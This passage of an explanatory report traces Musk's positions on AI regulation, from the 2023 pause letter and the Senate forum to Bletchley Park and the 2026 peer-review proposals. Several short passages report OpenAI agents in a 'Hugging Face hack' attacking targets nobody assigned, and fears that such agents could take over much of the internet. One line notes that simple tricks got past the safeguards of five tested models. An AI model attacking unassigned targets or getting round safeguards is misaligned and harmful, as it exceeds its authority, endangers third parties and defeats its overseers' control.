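A pause could also fail even if everyone who joined it kept their word. A company that stayed out, in China or elsewhere, would gain on the rest, which is the competitive problem Musk had described to the governors. Those that joined could keep buying chips and running small experiments, then train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. They could also make GPT-4 more capable without any forbidden training by connecting it to other software. The signatories set a minimum length for the pause but did not say what evidence would justify ending it.

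The institute pointed out that society had halted dangerous technologies before, such as human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they differ from AI, which several of the world's richest companies were competing to sell.

### Criticism from both sides

The first paper that the institute cited in the letter as evidence of "profound risks" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who were among its angriest critics. The four responded on 31 March that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds", and that the real harms came from what people and companies were already doing with AI, such as exploiting workers and flooding the world with synthetic text. They wanted rules that made companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results. They agreed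 with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these.

In reply, Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper only meant claiming its authors' support for the sentence that cited it. This was a poor defence, because the letter's sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and the paper had argued that language models string words together without understanding them.

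His other reply was stronger, because audits, liability and watermarks would all help with present harms, and a government could adopt them without believing anything about digital minds. But the critics were right about the pause itself. The institute had exempted existing products, so halting the training of future models would have done nothing for the people those products were hurting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he expected a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking the chips and prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, by airstrike if necessary.

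If Yudkowsky was right about the danger, six months was far too short, since safety researchers had been working on the problem for two decades without solving it. His plan carried a serious risk of its own, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The institute has since moved somewhat closer to his position. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence with no fixed end date, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developing it would be safe.

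### What happened in the six months

No major AI company announced a pause, and no government ordered one. At an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans, though nobody outside the company could check.

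Google was clearly doing what the signatories wanted to stop. It announced on 10 May 2023 that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it said the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic and Meta had also released new models in July.

In September 2023, Tegmark told the Guardian that the letter had more impact than he expected because it made people feel able to voice their fears about AI. Governments did pay more attention to AI safety that year, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn some of that attention anyway.

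### The founding of xAI

Musk was also building up an AI company during these months. The main dates in 2023 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk registers X.AI in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 14 April | The Nevada registration becomes public |
| 12 July | Musk publicly launches xAI |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the date on the letter |
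| Early November | xAI releases its first chatbot, Grok, to a limited group |

Musk was the new company's only director, and Jared Birchall, who managed his money, was its secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Registering a company takes little more than a form and a fee, so a better sign of how far his plans had got is a Business Insider report, repeated by Silicon Republic in April, that Musk had recently bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips AI companies use for training. If they were A100s or H100s, that many could match GPT-4's training in two to six months, by the calculation above.

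When the registration became public, AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) noted that Musk had founded an apparent rival to OpenAI despite calling for a pause. The obvious charge was that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. At the end of March, before the public knew about X.AI, Tegmark had told Reuters that a version of this charge was "hilarious" and that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

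The terms of the letter make the charge plausible. A limit set at GPT-4 would have restricted OpenAI, and soon Google, but a new company could have trained models up to that level without breaking it. Grok's first version was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own account, so the pause Musk asked of other companies would not have delayed his own, whatever his reasons for signing.

But a six-month pause would not have given Musk enough time to catch up. xAI did not have a model roughly as good as GPT-4 until Grok-2 in August 2024, 17 months after the letter. The pause was also very unlikely to happen, so the letter was a poor way to gain a commercial advantage. Musk had been giving much the same warnings for almost nine years, and Bengio and thousands of others signed the letter with no such company to protect. The dates show that Musk had an undisclosed interest, but not that he signed because of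 it. Judging his motives more broadly requires evidence beyond this letter.

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed that he was setting up xAI when he signed the letter, according to Robertson (2026), who reported live from the courtroom. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it. Robertson placed the signing shortly before xAI's incorporation, but the company was registered in Nevada 13 days before the date on the letter, which makes Savitt's question more awkward for Musk.

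Musk's answer does not explain his silence. The letter did not bind the companies, but its signatories also wanted governments to impose a binding moratorium if the companies refused. An open letter works by persuasion, so readers have good reason to want to know whether a famous signatory is about to compete with the companies he wants to stop. Musk's point about the other signatories better supports the claim that the letter was not his scheme, but Savitt had asked about disclosure.

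Savitt also made the letter part of a larger argument. Axios reported that, over hours of questioning, he implied that Musk's safety concerns sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel". This claim fits March 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, better than it fits February 2020, when Musk wrote that Tesla should be regulated too.

### "Dario is right": September 2026

Three and a half years later, Musk again seemed to back a slowdown. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Musk reposted it on X within hours with the comment "Dario is right", which Bates (2026) used as her headline. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman then also agreed, on 12 September.

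Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, not to halt, so that they had time to make each one safe and outsiders had time to confirm it. Under his three-part plan, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

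He considered the matter urgent because AI was now helping to build its successors and because, in the Hugging Face hack, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

In the same essay, Amodei also criticised the letter Musk had signed, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about controlling such behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for research but a weaker one to a pause for writing rules, since governments could have used the six months to set up the auditing and tracking that nobody had in place.

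Musk soon narrowed his endorsement. According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news organisation, he said he agreed with Amodei that AI posed major safety risks but had not accepted the whole plan for slowing down and regulating it. On that account, "Dario is right" referred to the risks and left open how much of the plan Musk supported, so the headlines about him backing a slowdown overstated his position.

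He made his own proposal at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September. The International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers to examine one another's models before release. 澎湃新闻 reported that he included xAI, and that he said companies should stop marking their own homework, rivals would raise the alarm if they found a problem, and the system could start quickly without a new regulator.

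This is pre-release review with no power to block a release. Rivals have the skill to test a frontier model and strong reasons to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on each other in exchange for the same treatment. Because they would examine finished models, a dangerous one could do harm inside the company before any rival saw it, as OpenAI's agents had done during a test. The industry would also run the arrangement itself, which Musk had told Rogan made regulatory capture more likely.

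At the summit Musk also mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. The criticism applies equally to him, since he had given odds at least as bad in Riyadh while raising money for xAI. SpaceX had also sold shares to the public months before the summit.

*Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Musk also called that week for American and Chinese labs to cooperate, which he had not proposed to the governors in 2017. Experts thought Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI agreement when they met the following week.

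Musk's competitive position was much as it had been in 2023. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that in July he conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. In August he reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) described the purchase as an attempt to catch up. A slowdown among the leaders would have suited Musk, yet he declined to endorse all of Amodei's plan. The plan would also have put evaluators inside xAI and might have limited how fast it could catch up.

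There is no sign that xAI delayed a model or slowed its training because of the post. OpenAI did take a first step. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

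## The September 2023 Senate forum: a "referee" for AI

Musk went to the US Senate on 13 September 2023, nine days before the end of the six months requested in the pause letter. Congress, unlike the governors and podcast hosts he had spoken to earlier, could pass a law creating the agency he wanted. He spoke to senators behind closed doors, then told reporters outside that AI needed a "referee". He had used the word on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, but this time it made headlines.

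### The meeting

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, convened the meeting, the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators. About 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Zuckerberg, Altman, Gates, Eric Schmidt, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Arvind Krishna of IBM. The others included Liz Shuler, leader of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias.

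Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). The senators sat in rows facing the guests' long table. Reporters could come in only at the start, and one told Connecticut Public (2023) that Musk and Zuckerberg, who had talked that summer about fighting each other in a cage, sat far apart.

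Schumer thought AI was too complicated for ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators "just listen", VentureBeat reported. Rounds said that closing the meeting would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and help lawmakers feel "comfortable" asking about a topic they might not know well, according to *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report. But senators could only submit questions to the guests in writing. Senator Cory Booker gave a better reason, that the organisers wanted people to feel comfortable speaking.

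### What Musk told the senators

The fullest account of Musk's remarks at the forum comes from an unnamed attendee cited in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). According to the attendee, Musk said AI could do tremendous good but also carried risks to civilisation. He was particularly worried about data centres large enough to be seen from space, with intelligence that is hard to comprehend. He said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China. He also told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to focus on what he called deeper AI.

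The gist is reliable. Musk confirmed to reporters that he had called AI "a double-edged sword", according to Euronews' *Elon Musk calls for AI 'referee' as tech moguls gather*. Other attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that he and Schmidt had raised existential risks. The remarks about cars and China come only from the unnamed source.

Edgerton took "deep AI" to mean deep learning, the technique of training large networks of simulated neurons. That is probably a misreading, because Tesla's driving software also uses deep learning, so Musk would have been contrasting deep learning with itself. Musk more likely meant the "deep intelligence in the network" that he had described to the governors in 2017.

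### The referee and the agency

Musk told reporters that the main lesson of the meeting was the need for "a referee". He said that sports are better with a referee because the players obey the rules and play fairly, and that a regulator would make sure companies acted safely and in the public interest. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* has the fullest version of these remarks.

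The comparison suits his argument about the race between companies, since players who trust the referee have less reason to cheat first. But a referee applies rules that someone else wrote and both teams already know, and no such rules existed for frontier models in 2023. The comparison also leaves out most of the people at risk, because the public would share the consequences of an AI disaster and, unlike spectators at a football match, couldn't go home.

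Musk also did not use the word "referee" consistently. In remarks two months later, the referee he described was closer to an observer (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). In 2026, according to Fortune, he wanted rival companies to review each other's models, with the government as a last resort.

At the Senate forum, Musk seems to have meant an agency with real power. He told reporters that an AI regulator that "stands on its own, similar to the FAA or FCC" was likely at some point. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and the use of radio frequencies. Musk knew both agencies well, because SpaceX needs the FAA's permission to launch rockets and the FCC's to run its Starlink satellites. Companies would need a similar AI agency's approval for at least some of what they do. The FCC is an independent commission, but the FAA is less independent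 because it is part of the Department of Transportation.

Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) cited a CNBC report that Musk had called for a federal department of AI. In the remarks Fox Business quotes, Musk made a forecast rather than a demand, though he plainly wanted some kind of regulator. He gave no date. When asked whether Congress was ready to take on the role, Musk said "not yet". Rounds agreed, telling reporters, "Are we ready to go out and write legislation? Absolutely not."

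Musk also said there was "some chance above zero that AI will kill us all", though he thought it was low. This was milder than much of what he had said before, but it still supports his case for regulation. He gave no figure, but if the chance were 1 percent, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. People who reject the argument have to dispute the 1 percent or doubt that a regulator could reduce it.

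### From insight to binding rules

Musk told reporters that the process would begin with a group formed to understand the situation, not with "jumping in at the deep end and making rules". Proposed rules would come next, followed by objections from industry and "sort of a consensus", and the rules would then become "law or regulation". This is his most detailed account of insight before oversight, and it sounds a lot like the procedure that US agencies follow under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The table compares the two.

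| Musk's sequence | Usual procedure for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Congress passes a statute giving an agency power over the subject |
| A group gains insight | The agency studies the problem, and may ask the public for information |
| Somebody proposes rules | The agency publishes a proposal and cites the statute that allows it |
| Industry objects | Anyone may comment, including companies, unions, researchers and private citizens |
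| A consensus emerges | The agency answers the significant comments and gives its reasons, but nobody has to agree |
| The rules become binding | The final rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, and opponents can challenge it in court |

The missing statute is the biggest difference. Musk's plan ended with rules becoming law, but an agency can make binding rules only if a law already allows it to. The Supreme Court tightened this limit in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. An existing agency therefore could not start licensing frontier models on its own. Musk's first step may need a statute too, because a group without legal powers learns only what the companies choose to tell it.

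A kinder reading is that Musk was describing how Congress itself might work, with senators learning about AI and then drafting a bill. Schumer had much the same plan. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he says senators will "listen and learn" and then rely on their committees. He also made Musk's argument for proactive regulation, that waiting until AI had taken hold in society would be too late. But in 2017 Musk had asked for insight into what companies were actually doing, and a three-minute speech by a chief executive provides very little of that. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the same point. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

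Seeking consensus is a worse problem, because it could give the industry a veto. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reports that Musk again used carmakers' resistance to seat belts as his example. If regulators had needed the carmakers' agreement, seat belts would have become compulsory even later.

Musk had described the last steps better in April 2023. PYMNTS reported his hope that the major AI companies would "grudgingly" accept an agency's rules. Regulators normally get grudging acceptance, and they do not have to wait for everyone to agree.

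### The show of hands

Schumer said that all the guests raised their hands when he asked whether government was "needed to play a role in regulating AI", the wording given in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Musk told reporters that "almost everyone" had, and called it a good sign.

The question was very easy to say yes to. Someone who wanted companies to send the government an annual safety report could raise a hand, and so could someone who wanted to ban unlicensed new models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 of the 22 guests wanted licensing, 7 wanted outside testing with no power to block a release, and 7 wanted existing agencies to use their current powers. All 22 would raise their hands, but if each group opposed the other two plans, no plan would get more than 8 votes.

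The guests disagreed about how to regulate AI. Some companies favoured licences, but Krishna of IBM opposed them. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards but cannot force AI companies to follow them. Zuckerberg defended open-source models, one of which Meta had released that July. In *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, Confino (2023) observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Schumer said that guests had mentioned licensing and testing but that "no consensus emerged yet".

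The unanimity also depended on the guest list. The second forum, in October, included the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto a week earlier that, as Miller put it, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Even so, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor at that forum, said the show of hands had established a baseline, so the question became what to regulate and how. A company that had agreed in front of more than 60 senators would find it awkward to argue later for no regulation at all. But it could still oppose every specific bill, as Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said executives do.

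### Warren, Hawley and the closed door

Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He did not see why senators would invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to give Congress tips on making them more money, and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat in Schumer's leadership team, attended but thought that billionaires who wanted to lobby for rules protecting their near-monopolies should do it in public. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) quotes her saying that the Senate already had hearings for such conversations, where senators can ask tough questions and some witnesses testify under oath.

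Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the forum to consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023).

These critics wanted more regulation than the organisers did. Warren and Graham had a bill to create a technology regulator that could issue licences. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed an independent body that would license high-risk AI systems and could audit them first. That was closer to an FAA for AI than anything the forum's hosts had proposed.

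Young replied by asking whom the critics would add to the guest list. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and held different views, which makes a joint plan to capture the regulator less likely. Schumer promised that any bill would still go through the committees. Some senators who were hard on the industry sided with the organisers. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with an exchange of ideas, and Blumenthal, Hawley's partner on the licensing proposal, said he would learn from any source willing to help. He also wanted every executive at the forum to testify under oath before his subcommittee, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*.

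Warren had the stronger argument. If the unnamed source is right, Musk told the people who write car safety law not to worry about self-driving cars at a time when NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Autopilot. He may well have meant only that cars cannot end civilisation, which is true and consistent with what he had said for years. At a hearing, a senator could have asked him about the investigation, but the forum was closed and did not allow direct questions. The public learned of the remark only through a leak.

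Schumer told reporters afterwards that later forums could be open to the public, but all nine were private.

### What Congress did next

Senators showed much less interest in the forums once the celebrities were gone. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023. It was about doomsday scenarios, Musk's main subject, but he did not attend. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability of disaster. Stuart Russell, one of the guests, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter.

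The hosts introduced their own bill in October 2023. It provided for reports on subjects such as AI in finance and for rewards to people who find software flaws, but it would not have created a regulator. In December Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

The forums' main product was a road map of policy suggestions that the four senators published in May 2024. Fortune (2024) called it the first comprehensive AI road map for Congress. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year of public money for AI research outside defence, the figure Schmidt had brought to the first forum. The industry therefore got a specific sum, at least on paper. The senators left most questions of regulation to the committees and did not propose a new agency, so Musk's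 idea of a referee got no further than discussion.

On the day of the first forum, Senate Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell predicted that Congress could finish AI legislation within a year, Axios (2023) reported. Three years later, she was still setting out principles for it. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her framework. Congress had meanwhile passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 against intimate deepfakes.

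By 2026 the White House openly opposed a body like the one Musk had forecast. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, it told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. Members of both parties still pursued AI legislation. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

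Hawley and Blumenthal were still working together after the Hugging Face hack, when they pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before the November elections, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

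As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not created an AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that day on three serious proposals to create one in the Commerce Department, with the power to block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Musk's "not yet" has therefore held for more than three years. His forecast of an agency "at some point" could still come true, but it cannot be proved wrong because he gave no date.

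For now, the nearest thing to a federal referee is the White House's SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and his colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Until Congress passes such a law, a later president could undo the arrangement. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government.

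## Bletchley Park, November 2023: an independent observer of AI companies

On 1 November 2023, Musk attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He told reporters there that he wanted a "third-party referee" that could "observe what leading AI companies are doing and at least sound the alarm", Reuters reported. Seven weeks earlier, he had told reporters in Washington that AI needed a referee, and had compared a future regulator to the FAA, which can ground aircraft. The referee he described at Bletchley would have much less power, since it would watch and warn before any rules were made.

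Villegas (2023) reports in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* that Musk worried governments would "jump the gun" and write rules without proper knowledge. He said he did not know what fair rules would be, and that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". In the same remarks he called AI potentially the most pressing existential risk, because it was advancing so fast. That urgency is in some tension with his call for insight first, because a more pressing danger leaves less time to study it before regulating.

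### The conversation with Sunak

The next evening Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, interviewed Musk on stage at Lancaster House in London. In Skeptic's lightly edited transcript, Sunak asks what governments should do about the risks of AI, and Musk answers that they have a role when public safety is at stake. He says most software doesn't endanger the public, because nobody dies when a phone app crashes, but a digital superintelligence might.

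He then addressed people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator and feared that one would crush innovation, slow them down and be annoying. "And it will be annoying," he said, "they're not wrong about that." But he said a referee was still a good thing. He dealt with regulators all over the world for his cars, rockets and satellites, and said he disagreed with less than one percent of their rules. That is useful testimony from a businessman, but annoyance is the smallest drawback of regulation, and a referee who can only observe would cause few of the others.

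Sunak also asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk replied that AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, perhaps tenfold, and that government was not used to moving at that speed. Although he had been asking governments to regulate AI for nine years, he thought that insight and "being able to highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful even with no firm regulations and no means of enforcement. Sunak wanted more, and replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that."

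### What an observer would need

The observer would first need access to the models. By Musk's figures, AI becomes five to ten times as capable each year, or about 2.2 to 3.2 times in six months, so an observer who studied only products already on sale would always be behind. Musk also told Sunak that a model is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers" and that people learn what it does by running it. The observer would learn little from reading the files and would have to use unreleased models at length, preferably including versions without the safeguards that companies add for customers. Sunak wanted to go further and look at models during training.

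An independent observer would need staff who can do this work, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. That makes hiring difficult but not hopeless, because the British government has since hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to test models.

An observer also needs protection from the companies it criticises, which can withdraw access or go to court if they dislike a report. In July 2023 Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the site. X accused the group of collecting data improperly and costing X advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech. A small group might not survive a lawsuit even if it wins, so an AI observer would need a legal right to its access and immunity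 for honest findings. Company employees who talked to the observer would need protection from dismissal.

Finally, someone has to be obliged to act on the warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is close to what Musk described. It investigates accidents and publishes its findings, but it can't order changes. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, but carmakers have no such duty. After the 2016 crash in Florida that killed a driver using Autopilot, the board asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In February 2020 its chairman said that five had responded, but that Tesla still hadn't after almost two and a half years.

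Musk's company had already shown how easily a firm can ignore an observer. His campaign for regulation, which he had called futile in 2018, also suggests that warnings are easy to ignore. An official observer would at least have evidence from inside the companies, which Musk lacked. But publicity works best when the people who hear a warning can protect themselves, as car buyers can by choosing a safer car. Most people at risk from a dangerous AI would never have bought it, so they couldn't protect themselves by choosing a different one.

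Even a well-staffed observer could not stop a company from training or releasing a model, and it would probably miss a project that a company hid from it. It also could not recall an open-source model that people had already downloaded. Musk told Sunak that such models were 6 to 12 months behind the closed ones and would eventually approach human intelligence, and he admitted, "I don't quite know what to do about it."

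Some warnings would be dangerous to make public. If an observer announced that a certain model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be telling terrorists which model to use. People who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the maker first and publish after a deadline, to give the maker time to fix them. An AI observer would need a similar procedure, probably one that includes telling a government.

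### "It's essential": inviting China

Henshall (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* that Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to say she was "deeply disturbed" that he had invited China to the summit, because China uses AI to curtail freedom. Musk told Sunak that the invitation was "essential". He said the objection he heard most often to any AI regulation was that China would ignore it and take the lead. He answered that China was willing to take part, and that AI safety had been his main subject when he met Chinese leaders earlier that year.

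This addressed companies that were Chinese to begin with, for which he had no answer in 2017. But it depended on Chinese leaders meaning what they told him, and attending a summit required very little of them. Truss was right about how China uses AI, but that is a weak reason to refuse to discuss a shared danger. The United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union without approving of how it was governed.

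Musk went too far when he added that without China the whole thing was "pointless". If tests stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, they have prevented that disaster whatever China does.

### What the summit produced

The first of the summit's three main results was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, as Seal reported. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration did not bind any government or company, and it did not create an independent referee for AI companies.

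The second was an agreement on testing. Sunak told Musk that governments and companies had agreed that governments should "ideally" test models before release. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the French firm Mistral, according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023). The agreement gave governments some of the access an observer needs, but only for as long as the companies chose to provide it. China signed the declaration but did not join the testing agreement, so on Musk's own view the testing agreement was pointless, even though it was the more practical of the two documents.

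The UK's AI Safety Institute was the third, and it came closest to the referee Musk had called for. It would examine advanced models and report on them, but it could not block their release. Sunak had already announced it in a speech on 26 October, so Musk can't take credit for it. In the same speech, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The institute was less independent than the "third party" Musk had asked for, since it belonged to a government department that also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. By the end of 2024, it and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Its record on warning the public was weaker. In May 2024 it published results for five models and found that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all of them, but it did not name the models, so the findings put little pressure on any one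 company. Naming them might have cost the institute its access, a risk that observers often face when they need companies' permission to test models.

Henshall writes that a few hours before the interview, Musk posted a cartoon mocking political leaders who claimed to take the risks of AI seriously. But on stage he thanked Sunak and said that the summit would "go down in history as being very important".

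### Criticism of the interview and the summit

Many British journalists disliked the interview. The New European called most of the discussion "asinine", citing Musk's view that killer robots should have a physical off switch. DatacenterDynamics described a "star-struck" Sunak acting as Musk's "personal chat-show host". The Spectator's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023) called the talk "essentially banal", the kind of conversation everyone had already had many times that year. Others objected to Musk as a guest because of the misinformation and hate speech on X.

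The Spectator's *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023) made a more serious complaint, asking why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape British regulation ahead of Parliament. In Sunak's defence, he could ask for advice without taking it, and he already had a plan that went further than Musk's. But Musk also owned an AI company, xAI, which released Grok to its first users within days. Skeptic's transcript contains no question about whether xAI would let the new institute test its models. Asking that would have been more useful than asking what AI might do for companionship.

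The other dispute was over which AI risks the summit should focus on. Seal describes tension between people who worried about existential risks and those more concerned with discrimination and misinformation. Just before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point in London on the first day, arguing that when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, the harm is existential for him.

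Losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm is terrible, but calling both that and human extinction "existential" makes it harder to decide what to do about either. The organisers could also point out that the declaration mentioned bias and privacy. Still, the critics were right that the summit's main practical result, testing the most advanced models for help with cyberattacks or weapons, would do little for the patient Harris described. Such tests would not uncover a fault in an insurer's much simpler program. He needs something closer to the right to an explanation and an appeal.

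### July 2026: rivals as referees

Musk returned to the idea of outside review in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, published on 23 July 2026. This time he wanted the leading AI companies, rather than the government, to do the reviewing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted the companies to hold a call about safety every few weeks and to give one another a week or two with each new frontier model before its release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the plan was not a reaction to it.

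The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* describes how the proposal would work. Rivals would use a company's model over the internet, without receiving a copy. If they found a serious danger, they would tell the company, and if it did nothing, they would tell the American or Chinese government, which could then restrict the release. Chinese labs would also take part, consistent with what Musk had told Sunak about China.

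He was responding to Hassabis, who had published his own proposal nine days earlier after discussing it with Musk for a few hours. Hassabis wanted a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The table compares Hassabis's plan with Musk's two.

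| | Musk, November 2023 | Musk, July 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | An independent third party | Rival AI companies | An industry-funded standards body |
| When | Not stated | A week or two before release | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who hears the warning first | The public | The company that made the model | The standards body itself |
| What can follow | Public pressure | Government restrictions, if the company does nothing | At first whatever the company agrees to, with formal rules possible later |
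| China's role | Essential | Chinese labs review and are reviewed | The United States leads |

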